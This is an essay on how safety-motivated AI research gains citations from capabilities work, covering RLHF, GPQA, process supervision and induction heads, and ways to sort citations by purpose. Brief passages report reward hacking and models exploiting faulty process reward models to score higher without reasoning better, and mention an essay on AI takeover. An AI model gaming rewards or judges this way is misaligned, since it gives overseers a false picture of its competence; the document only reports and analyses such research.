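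But the field has also grown. The three conferences accepted about 2.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a paper cited by the same share of their papers in both years would have gained about 2.5 times as many citations a year. The number of safety papers grew more than fifteenfold, so citations to a paper that only safety researchers read could have risen steeply after 2022 even if no company had used it.

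One way to deal with this is to compare the growth in the paper's citations with the growth for a similar paper that no product adopted:

effect of adoption ≈ (adopted paper's citations after ÷ before) ÷ (other paper's citations after ÷ before)

Suppose that 40% of safety papers cite each of two papers throughout, and that only one of the two is adopted in products. Outside safety, 0.2% of papers cite each one through 2022. From 2023, 5% cite the adopted paper, while 0.2% still cite the other. At the three conferences, citations of the adopted paper would rise from 29 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, a factor of about 30, and citations of the other from 29 to 321, a factor of about 11. On these invented rates, adoption accounts for a factor of only 2.7, and the growth of safety research for most of the rest. The ratio between the two papers would have been larger in 2023, at 366 citations to 53, because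 safety research had not yet grown so much. The first year or two after ChatGPT should therefore show the effect of product use most clearly.

Two problems remain. Commercial use of RLHF had already begun with InstructGPT, ten months before ChatGPT, and later papers compete with earlier ones for citations. Someone describing how they trained a chatbot can cite InstructGPT or DPO and leave out the 2017 paper. Most of the new citations from adoption could therefore go to the later papers, and the 2017 paper's citation history would then understate the effect on this line of work as a whole.

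Later papers such as DPO may also add to the 2017 paper's citations, since many authors cite the whole sequence. The 7,231 works that cite DPO all date from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release. If one in four of them also cites the 2017 paper, they account for about 1,800 of its citations.

### Similar papers that companies did not adopt

Two papers by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors are natural comparisons for the 2017 paper. They were written around the same time and for similar reasons, but neither introduced a method that became a standard step in training chatbots.

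*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the requirement that an autonomous system should be helpful and "pose no unwarranted risks". It describes the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the person's objective, but at first only the person knows it, so the robot has a reason to learn it from what the person does.

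*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, 2017) deals with badly written rewards. Its method treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent works out which objectives are still plausible and acts cautiously. The results suggest that this helps prevent harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The paper is an especially close match for the one by Christiano and colleagues because both appeared at the same conference in the same year.

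Suppose an index shows, on a single date, that the adopted paper has many times the citations of the other two. We would expect this if product use drives citations, but also if the 2017 method worked better and companies and researchers both adopted it for that reason.

An engineer could use the method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which is some evidence for the second explanation. A reviewer noted in 2017 that the paper had little theory and no guarantees, but that its method was competitive with training on the true reward and needed relatively little human effort. People gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

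The cooperative game was much harder to use. At each step, the earlier way of solving it had to consider every possible rule for what the person would do under each objective they might have, and the number of rules grew exponentially with the number of objectives. With 5 actions and 10 possible objectives, there are 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly 10 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and Fisac, 2018) describes this problem and presents a more efficient method that still finds the best solution, but by then the preference method was already working on Atari games. Inverse reward design also relied on approximations.

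The papers differ in other ways that could affect citations. OpenAI and DeepMind both publicised the 2017 paper, and its method was useful to people who weren't worried about AI risk. With only two papers on the other side of the comparison, chance could also make a big difference. A better comparison would use many safety-motivated methods that worked about equally well, some adopted and some not. Such a set would be hard to assemble, because how well a method works strongly affects whether companies adopt it.

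### Default references

Once a method is standard, a paper can collect citations from people who have hardly thought about it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the 2017 paper "the primary reference". The same passage describes earlier work that trained agents on human feedback, including TAMER, which it names as one of the first systems with an approach similar to modern RLHF. Researchers who want to trace the idea might cite TAMER, but those who need one reference for a sentence on training will probably use the one they found in the textbook or the last paper they read.

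A small model shows how much this can add. Suppose that each citation leads on average to q further citations, from authors who take it over from someone else's reference list. Those citations lead to more in turn, so one author who finds the paper independently produces this many citations in total:

1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1 / (1 − q), as long as q is below 1

If q is 0.5, each independent citation turns into two, and if q is 0.8, it turns into five. Product use can raise both the number of independent citations and this multiplier, because more people have their own reason to cite the paper, and each reference list reaches more readers who are about to write a similar sentence. The value of q for RLHF papers is unknown, but it doesn't need to be very high to matter.

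Copying references weakens the link between a paper's citation count and anyone's judgement of the paper, because only those who cite it independently need to have judged it. We can't infer motive from copying, since a safety researcher can copy a default reference as easily as an engineer at a chatbot company.

Famous papers also have an advantage because credit goes to those who already have it, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the traditional form of this effect to status, visibility and accumulated citations, all of which human readers can see. The RLHF papers' early lead could therefore keep growing after the original reason for it had gone. For example, people would still cite InstructGPT in their introductions even if everyone stopped using PPO.

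### Company money

Commercial interest can also raise citations through the research that companies fund. Gnewuch and Ruas used the commercial index Scopus to study 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, mainly from 2018 to 2022. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements and sorted them into two groups, companies and public or non-profit bodies.

| Funding in the acknowledgements | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
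|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The typical company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical paper with public or non-profit funding, and almost nine times as many as the typical paper with no recorded funding. The mean is far above the median in every group because a few papers have very high citation counts.

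The study's medians are a fairer comparison than its headline result, which looks even more dramatic but is much weaker evidence. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers from the last five years have at least h citations each. It was 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for those with public or non-profit funding, so company-funded papers needed fewer citations to count as high-impact.

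Funding type accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations, not 13.3% as they write. Their figure comes from a correlation of 0.133, which has to be squared to give the share of variation explained.

The difference also doesn't show that money causes citations. Companies may fund teams that were going to do well anyway, and they hire people who are already well known. One explanation Gnewuch and Ruas offer is that companies release tools, datasets and models that other researchers build on and then have to cite, such as PyTorch, which Meta created. This is closer to what happened with RLHF. Companies citing one another explains less. Company-funded papers cited each other about 2 percentage points more than average, but the tendency to cite papers from the same group was even stronger in the other two groups.

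This study doesn't include the RLHF papers. The 2017 paper and InstructGPT both appeared at NeurIPS, which Gnewuch and Ruas replaced with another conference because Scopus could not supply its papers. The study also relies on acknowledgements, and employees who write a paper as part of their job often have no outside funder to thank, so some of the most commercial research may be in the group with no funding. If so, the real gap between company research and the rest is probably larger than the table suggests.

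### When AI chooses the references

Language models now help write many papers, including choosing what to cite. Alemohammad and colleagues tested how eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic choose citations. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each prompt gave a model 30 of these papers at random and asked for a short review or opinion piece that cited no more than ten. The team kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts.

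The twelve most popular papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model. They would have received 15.6% if the models had picked at random. Although each paper came up about 30 times, every model left at least two uncited, and one left 20 uncited.

The models' preferences were also largely similar, with an average correlation of 0.65. Models from different companies had nearly as much in common as models from the same company. Using a mixture of models therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the best mixture still had about 55% of the average model's excess concentration.

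Eight human experts did the same task for 53 of the prompts. Their twelve most popular papers received 18.9% of the citations, compared with the 18.7% expected from random choice on these prompts. For the models, the share ranged from 24.5% to 31.9% on the same prompts. One expert did a large part of the work, so the human result is less certain than the number of experts suggests, but the results were similar without that person's answers.

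The models shared a preference for papers on core methods and theory over papers on applications. This wasn't the Matthew effect, because the models couldn't see which papers were famous, and the team had excluded both obscure papers and classics by choosing only those with 50 to 500 citations. An index of how central a paper's abstract was to the field's methods correlated at 0.54 with the models' preferences and 0.26 with the experts'. The models' preference remained after other models reworded all the titles and abstracts. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open where it came from. The models may have absorbed researchers' citation habits during training, or they may have arrived at a similar idea of what a citable paper looks like.

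These models seem more likely to cite general training methods such as RLHF or DPO. A paper that applies RLHF to one safety problem, such as toxic answers, could get fewer citations as a result. But the same tendency might help a theoretical safety paper like *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which no chatbot company needed. On this evidence, AI-written reference lists would favour methods over applications, whether or not the method is in a product. They would add to the effect of product use mainly because products tend to adopt general methods.

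How much they add depends on how short the reference list is. In trial runs without the ten-paper limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, with no detectable preference for particular papers. Real reference lists are longer than ten, but they also draw on vastly more than 30 candidate papers.

The team then let eight of the models write the literature for eleven more rounds, adding each round's 120 AI-written papers to the pool. The original papers became rare, and their share of all citations fell to 15.6%. But when one appeared on a model's list, its chance of being cited rose from 33% to about 63% on average. The team compared papers within single lists and found that rarity itself contributed to the rise. A paper of the kind the models prefer is more likely to be cited when the list has fewer others like it.

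## Other safety-motivated work taken up for capabilities

Capabilities researchers have also adopted safety-motivated work very different from RLHF, the best-known example. GPQA (2023) is a set of test questions, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compares two ways of training a reward model, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains a mechanism inside language models. None of these papers appeared at NeurIPS, so they aren't in the listing that gives InstructGPT's citation count.

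### GPQA

In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to a summary on the leaderboard site Steel.dev, experts in each subject wrote the questions. Other experts with PhDs in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% if we discount mistakes they later identified. Highly skilled people from outside the field reached only 34%, even with more than 30 minutes and unrestricted use of the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

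According to the software company MindStudio's blog, Rein's motive was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. His profile on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, supports this. It lists safety and scalable oversight among his interests and includes a paper from the same period, "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts".

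An experiment on oversight needs a supervisor who doesn't know the answer and can't look it up, and a researcher who does know it. In a debate, for example, two experts or two models argue for different answers, and a non-expert decides between them. If non-experts chose correctly 60% of the time after a debate, it would have closed 26 of the 40 points between the 34% accuracy of unaided non-experts and the 74% accuracy of experts. Easy questions would leave no gap to close, and if even experts couldn't answer, nobody could score the result.

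A company that wants to measure capabilities needs only GPQA's questions and answer key. The questions are hard enough to leave room for progress, a web search doesn't give the answers away, and a program can mark responses instantly. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions selected for difficulty and quality. The research group Epoch AI made it one of the first two benchmarks on its public hub for tracking trends in AI capabilities. Because so many developers publish scores, Epoch AI also compares their figures with its own measurements.

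OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports GPQA Diamond scores of 96.0% for Astra and, in the same table, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra's lead over Gemini is one or two questions. OpenAI puts these scores under "Academic", beside a test of advanced mathematics, and has a separate "Alignment" table for matters such as whether the model tries to get around restrictions.

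This kind of use may add nothing to GPQA's citation count. The announcement gives no reference for GPQA, although its footnotes give full references for two papers on reading sheet music. Even a full reference on a company web page probably wouldn't count. GPQA's citations must come mostly from research papers and technical reports, so the count may understate how much companies use the test.

In an interview recorded in September 2025, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein called GPQA mostly saturated or close to it, meaning that the best models' scores had little room left to rise. He discussed it as one of the increasingly hard tests that people use to show that one AI system is smarter than another. By then he was working at METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, on measuring the length of tasks they can complete.

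Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 94.1% for its model Mythos 5 in June 2026 and planned to stop reporting the benchmark, according to Buntz (2026), in *How Claude Fable 5 stacks up against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5*. Vals AI, an independent tester, has already stopped running it on new models, and its archived page, *GPQA Diamond*, shows a top score of 95.45% as of September 1, 2026. GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3% on the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, another independent tester. The same page gives 65% for PhD experts and 34% for non-experts, but these figures come from the full set of 448 questions, so they aren't directly comparable with scores on the Diamond subset.

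Safety measures can also lower a model's score. Claude Fable 5 has filters that block many questions about biology, and when the model refused a question, Vals AI passed it to an older model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a GPQA Diamond score of 93.18% with this arrangement, and about 56% when refusals counted as failures. A developer who wanted the highest score on a test created for safety research would have a reason to weaken the filters.

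Saturation matters much less for oversight research, which depends on the gap between the answers non-experts can work out alone and those in the answer key. A better model doesn't close that gap, and one that knows nearly all the answers may even be a more realistic stand-in for a system that knows more than its supervisors. Oversight researchers could therefore still be citing GPQA after companies have moved on to harder tests.

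### Rewarding each step of a solution

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. In outcome supervision, the reward model learns from whether the final answer is right, while in process supervision it learns from people's judgements of each step. The difference matters because a language model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which outcome supervision treats as a success.

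The OpenAI team mainly presents the work as a way to make models reason more reliably, which is as much a capabilities goal as a safety goal. But they also describe its advantages for alignment, citing an essay by Ajeya Cotra on how ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover. They published their data hoping to encourage alignment research.

For "Let's Verify Step by Step", a model based on GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. People then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting training set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from the current reward model, because each one was certain to contain a mistake that the reward model had missed.

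The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these gives the score for a solution with n steps:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a solution has ten steps and each gets 0.99, the score is 0.90. If one step gets 0.2 instead, the score falls to 0.18, so a single doubtful step is enough to put a solution far down the ranking.

In the main test, the language model wrote many solutions to each problem, the reward model picked the one with the highest score, and a program checked that solution's final answer. The reward model trained with process supervision picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems held out from training. The one trained with outcome supervision did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The advantage of process supervision grew with the number of solutions per problem.

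The team then tried the reward models on recent exams, which were too new to have been in the language model's training data:

| Exam | Problems | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
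| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

Process supervision did best on every exam. Outcome supervision did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the competition problems.

These comparisons weren't entirely fair, since the two reward models had been trained on different solutions. The outcome-supervised model had about ten times as many, but the team had chosen the process-supervised model's solutions to be especially informative. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which both models learned from the same solutions. Human labeling would have been too expensive, so the large process reward model supplied the labels. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the methods on grade-school problems. The OpenAI team think this was because that study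 used much less step-by-step feedback.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" argues that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved and encourages reasoning that people can follow. A right answer is only a proxy for good behaviour, and a model might learn to exploit it. Process supervision also performed better than rewarding only right answers, so its alignment tax was negative, and the team hoped this would lead to wider adoption.

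The experiments support the claim about performance much better than the claim about safety. The team never used the reward model to train the language model that wrote the solutions. They showed that process supervision makes the reward model better at picking out correct solutions, but not that it produces language models whose reasoning is more honest or easier to check. They acknowledged that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

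Many of the researchers who took up process supervision wanted better performance in mathematics, and human labels were an obvious expense to remove. *PRM800K* had needed hundreds of thousands of them, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) aims to automate the labelling. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) tries to outperform both the ordinary process reward model and an automated version called Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd labels a step by having a language model finish the solution from that point eight times. The share of attempts that reach the right answer indicates how good the step was, so six successes would give 0.75.

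This kind of automation weakens the safety argument because nobody has approved the reasoning. A step gets a high score if it tends to lead to the right answer, even if a person would find it confusing or wrong. This is outcome supervision applied to individual steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) also does without known answers, using more computing to check the solutions. The prompt for its process reward model is "Let's verify step by step."

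Another line of work replaced the learned judge with a program that checks the final answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that this removed the opportunity to game a learned reward model, and that process reward models bring it back. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a language model trained directly on the scores of process reward models can exploit their flaws to get higher scores without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models also usually fail to generalise to mathematics harder than that in the standard datasets.

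Lightman and colleagues also worried about exploitation, specifically that rewarding outcomes would teach models to get good results in bad ways. The later papers address a different risk, that models will learn to please a faulty judge. A program that checks only the final answer is hard to fool about that answer, but training that relies on it drops the checks on reasoning, which were the part of process supervision that mattered most for safety.

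Researchers cite the 2023 paper even when they use a different method. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and *VeriGate* both discuss it as earlier work before presenting their own ways of giving feedback on individual steps. The first uses programs to check the steps, so its reward needs neither human labels nor a learned judge.

### From a mechanism to a test for new architectures

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) has the clearest safety motive of the three papers. The team, from Anthropic, writes that its ultimate motivation is the theory that reverse engineering neural networks might help people be confident that the networks are safe. The team studied in-context learning, a language model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict what comes later. This ability matters for safety because a model's behaviour can change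 as it reads, in ways that its developers didn't see during training. Some researchers also suspected that in-context learning might involve a hidden process inside the model that pursues goals of its own, but the team found no evidence of one.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, components called attention heads move information between tokens. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". This takes two heads in different layers:

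1. The first head adds information to each token about the token before it. "Sat" now includes the information that "cat" came just before.
2. The second head, the induction head, starts from the latest "cat" and searches for a token with "cat" before it. It finds "sat" and makes that a more likely prediction.

The same process works on random tokens that never appeared together in training, so the model isn't just remembering common phrases.

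Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training and removed individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different point, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

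The team measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. The loss was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token, meaning the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times the probability. Strangely, the gap was about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters.

The team suggest that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size, but they call their evidence preliminary, and for large models it is mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided some support. Removing every induction head from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on artificial sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing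 equal numbers of other heads made little difference.

People designing alternatives to the transformer found another use for this work. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models process text in order and keep a memory of fixed size, so the computation grows almost in proportion to length. But in 2022 they were still worse than transformers at predicting text.

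Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the induction heads hypothesis to look for the reason. If most in-context learning depends on recalling what followed an earlier token, a good architecture should pass a simple test of this ability. They tried two such tests on small two-layer models. In the induction head task, the model had to recall which token came after a special marker in a sequence of 30. In associative recall, an older task, it had to remember several pairs and supply the second half of one.

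| Type of model | Correct on induction head task | Correct on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86% |
| H3 (the team's new design) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space models. Fu and colleagues concluded from their failures that they had trouble remembering a token after a particular event and comparing tokens across a sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both:

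output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three signals calculated from the input, and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. Suppose the sequence contains the pair "a 3" and later another "a". SSM_shift keeps a short record of recent tokens, so when 3 arrives, the first multiplication can detect that "a" came just before it and let 3 through. SSM_diag stores the 3, and when "a" appears again, the multiplication by Q retrieves the 3. Like the pair of attention heads, the layer connects a token to the one before it and uses that connection when the earlier token returns.

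H3 also predicted ordinary text better than two other state space models. Its perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, was 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 24.9 for S4D (lower is better). A transformer scored 20.6, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers did better than the transformer, at 19.6.

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) name induction heads as one of two tasks that gave them the intuition for their design. Earlier state space models updated their memory by the same rule for every token, so they couldn't keep an important word and ignore the filler around it. In Mamba, the rule depends on the current token.

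On the induction head task, Gu and Dao trained a small Mamba model on sequences of 256 tokens, and it still scored perfectly on sequences of 1,048,576 tokens, 4,096 times the training length. No other method worked beyond twice the training length, although Gu and Dao lacked the memory to test attention models past 16,384 tokens. In language modelling, Mamba with about 3 billion parameters beat transformers of the same size and matched some twice as large. It also generated text up to five times as fast as a similar transformer. These are capabilities results, and a cheaper model that handles longer texts has commercial value.

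It is hard to judge how much of this the induction heads paper made possible. The mathematics of state space models came from elsewhere, and the designers already had associative recall as a test. But Gated State Spaces scored 78% on associative recall and barely above chance on the induction head task, so the newer task made the weakness much more obvious. The paper also gave designers a reason to think they could learn something about real language models from a toy problem. It probably helped, but they might well have found the same weakness without it.

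Other designers have since adopted the task. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) cites Olsson and colleagues for the task and proves that a state space model can solve it. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) tests a new architecture on a version with seven symbols. *Geometric SSM* (2025) extends the task so that it takes several tokens in a row to trigger the recall, and credits the original task to the H3 and Mamba papers. It still cites Olsson and colleagues for the connection to in-context learning, but a later designer could easily leave them out.

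The explanation is also still used for its original purposes. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, describes induction heads when discussing how to interpret language models, so its citation is clearly a safety citation. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how training produces induction heads, and finds that in a simplified transformer, the time until one appears grows with the square of the text length. This result could help safety researchers anticipate sudden changes in a model or help developers train models faster, and we can't tell which from the citation alone.

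### Tests, methods and explanations

People cite a test like GPQA when they run it and publish the result. The number of potential citers is very large because the test is inexpensive to run, almost anyone with a new language model has a reason to run it, and doing so requires no knowledge of scalable oversight. These citations should become less common once every good model gets nearly the same score, because the test will no longer help show that a new model is better.

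A method gets cited when people apply it or try to improve it. Doing either requires training a model, which limits how many people can do it, but the citations can continue after the method falls out of use. Researchers who propose an improvement need a baseline, and those who reject a learned judge still have to explain what they are rejecting. *Let's Verify Step by Step* can therefore keep being cited even if most developers stop using process reward models.

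An explanation reaches capabilities work when it inspires a design. This is probably the rarest of the three, and citation counts reflect its effects especially poorly. If the induction heads paper helped Gu and Dao design Mamba, it gets one citation from them, but thousands of people could then use Mamba and cite only the Mamba paper. So a safety-motivated paper could contribute a lot to capabilities even if most of its citations came from people studying how models work.

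Because of these differences, no single correction would work for all of these papers. Discounting citations from papers that train chatbots might remove much of the inflation for InstructGPT, but it would miss the papers on state space models that cite the induction heads paper, since many of those models have only been trained on toy sequences. It could also discount a citation of GPQA from a study that trains a chatbot to help non-experts check another model's answers, which is the kind of research Rein made the questions for.

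## Sorting citations by who cites and for what purpose

One way to separate safety citations from capabilities citations is to look at the citing works. In 2020, the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database's compilers found that they needed to do this. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning very powerful future systems.) They wanted to help donors assess safety organisations and recorded a citation count for nearly every paper that had one. To keep popular borderline papers from dominating, they suggested starting at the top of the most-cited list and skipping any paper that wasn't sufficiently devoted to the subject.

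But skipping a paper discards all its citations, including those from safety researchers. Someone also has to decide which papers are borderline. In the online discussion of the database, a researcher who had co-written one of the listed papers challenged the compilers' decisions. The compilers had included AugMix, a 2019 paper on robustness, a system's ability to stay reliable when conditions differ from those in its training. They had left out another 2019 robustness paper with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks. The omitted paper had four times as many citations as AugMix and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. The critic thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the organisations whose papers the compilers had set out to collect.

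One of the compilers answered that Hendrycks's papers were very borderline and probably didn't belong in the database, because somebody would have done the work even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. The critic agreed that similar papers would probably have appeared within three years, but thought the same test would exclude most of the papers from DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

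They also disagreed about verification, which means proving that a neural network will behave correctly for a whole range of inputs. Two early papers had found promising ways to do this, and many other researchers were building on them. The critic suspected that the database would have included similar work from a small safety institute if few academics had noticed it, which would mean that wide uptake counted against a paper.

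The compiler was open to including papers that had started a productive line of safety research, but couldn't tell from the abstracts which ones had. The compiler needed to know whether safety papers cited the work, which a raw citation count doesn't show. Checking by hand was too much work for a side project. Researchers have since automated parts of this task, mostly for other purposes.

### Citations from within a field

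Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, counted the citations of 692 papers on bias in AI in two ways. One count came from OpenAlex and covered citations from everywhere. The other covered only citations from papers among the 692. The ratio between them gives an idea of how much of a topic's audience lies outside the collection:

| Topic | Papers | Total citations for each one from within the collection |
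|---|---|---|
| Health and clinical AI | 115 | 76.7 |
| Language models | 151 | 50.1 |
| Graph-based methods | 38 | 35.8 |
| General fairness | 319 | 28.1 |
| Recommender systems | 69 | 23.1 |

Health papers, which have an obvious second audience in medicine, have the highest ratio. They have more total citations than the papers on language models, but fewer from within the collection. Counting only citations from within the field therefore reverses the order of these two groups, as we would expect if outside readers had raised the total for health.

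However, the ratios greatly overstate how many citations come from outsiders. The 692 papers average 93.5 citations each, and by these ratios only about one to four of those come from within the collection. Far more than 692 papers deal with bias in AI, and a citation from any of the others counts as coming from an outsider.

InstructGPT would have the same problem. The language model that classified papers from three large machine learning conferences labelled 2,262 of those from 2022 onwards as safety. Even if all of them cited InstructGPT, they would account for only 12% of its 18,387 citations. This limit comes from the size of the collection, so it would be the same for any paper with as many citations.

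Within-field counts are more useful for comparing papers with one another. For example, we could rank InstructGPT and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by how many of the same 2,262 safety papers cite each. This would exclude most citations from people who only wanted to build a chatbot, but it would still include safety papers that cite InstructGPT only to explain where the model they studied came from.

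Keywords are an easier way to define a field. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, used them to test whether people who build reward models draw on research into evaluation metrics, which also score a model's answers. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field per year and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for each field's keywords. For reward models, these were "reward", "reinforcement" and "policy". Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to works with one of these words, while citations between the two fields made up less than 10%.

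The same search would be easy to run on the works that cite InstructGPT, but its accuracy would depend on the search terms. The word "policy", for example, also appears in papers about government.

### Clusters of papers

Researchers can also use citation links to define a field. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, maintains a map of science that clusters papers by their citation links. Toner and Acharya (2022) used this map in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* to look for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be.

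They first searched for phrases such as "adversarial example", "human feedback" and "AI alignment". They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers matched and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers looked relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

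| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

This method finds papers that a keyword search would miss because they use different terms. But Toner and Acharya concluded that reward learning fit AI safety less well than the other two areas did. They knew of individual researchers who worked on it because goals are hard to specify, but much of the work in the clusters seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. The most cited paper was a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations. Research on learning from people therefore had a large audience outside safety even before ChatGPT.

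"Relevant" in the table means only that a paper is on the topic. For one of the reward-learning clusters, the brief gives a share of 81% in the main text but 56% in an appendix. The appendix also gives a slightly lower figure for another cluster. Depending on which figures are right, between 63% and 72% of the papers in the three clusters are about learning a reward. The share written to reduce risks from AI is probably much smaller. If we counted every citation from these clusters as a safety citation, we would include many from ordinary robotics.

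The clusters could also leave out safety work. Toner and Acharya note that reward-learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning might belong to a cluster mainly about deep reinforcement learning, which they wouldn't count as safety. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* is one such paper.

Papers that explicitly discuss the dangers of advanced AI were in another part of the map. Toner and Acharya found a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI, which they described separately because less than half of it was AI research. They judged only 41% of the cluster relevant to safety. It contains "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned worries about AI into technical research problems, but the cluster's most cited work is *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's popular book about machines overtaking human intelligence.

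"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (2014) has more than twice as many citations as any other paper in the interpretability clusters. In it, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus presented a way to see what happens inside a network that classifies images. Toner and Acharya call it the go-to reference on interpretability. But Zeiler and Fergus also used their method to improve the design of a leading network, which made it recognise images more accurately. Anyone who wanted a good image classifier therefore had a reason to cite the paper, even if they didn't care how the classifier worked. The brief doesn't separate these citations from the rest because it sorts papers, not individual citations.

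### What the citation is for

A citation's function is the purpose it serves in the citing text. The best-known scheme for classifying functions comes from Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*. Their dataset, SciCite, contains 11,020 passages with citations, from papers in computer science and medicine. People sorted the citations into three categories:

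- **Background** (58%): the citation gives context about a problem, concept or topic.
- **Method** (29%): the citing paper uses a method, tool, approach or dataset.
- **Result comparison** (13%): the citing paper compares its results with those of the cited work.

Cohan and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels. The usual measure of its accuracy is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its labels that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

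F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

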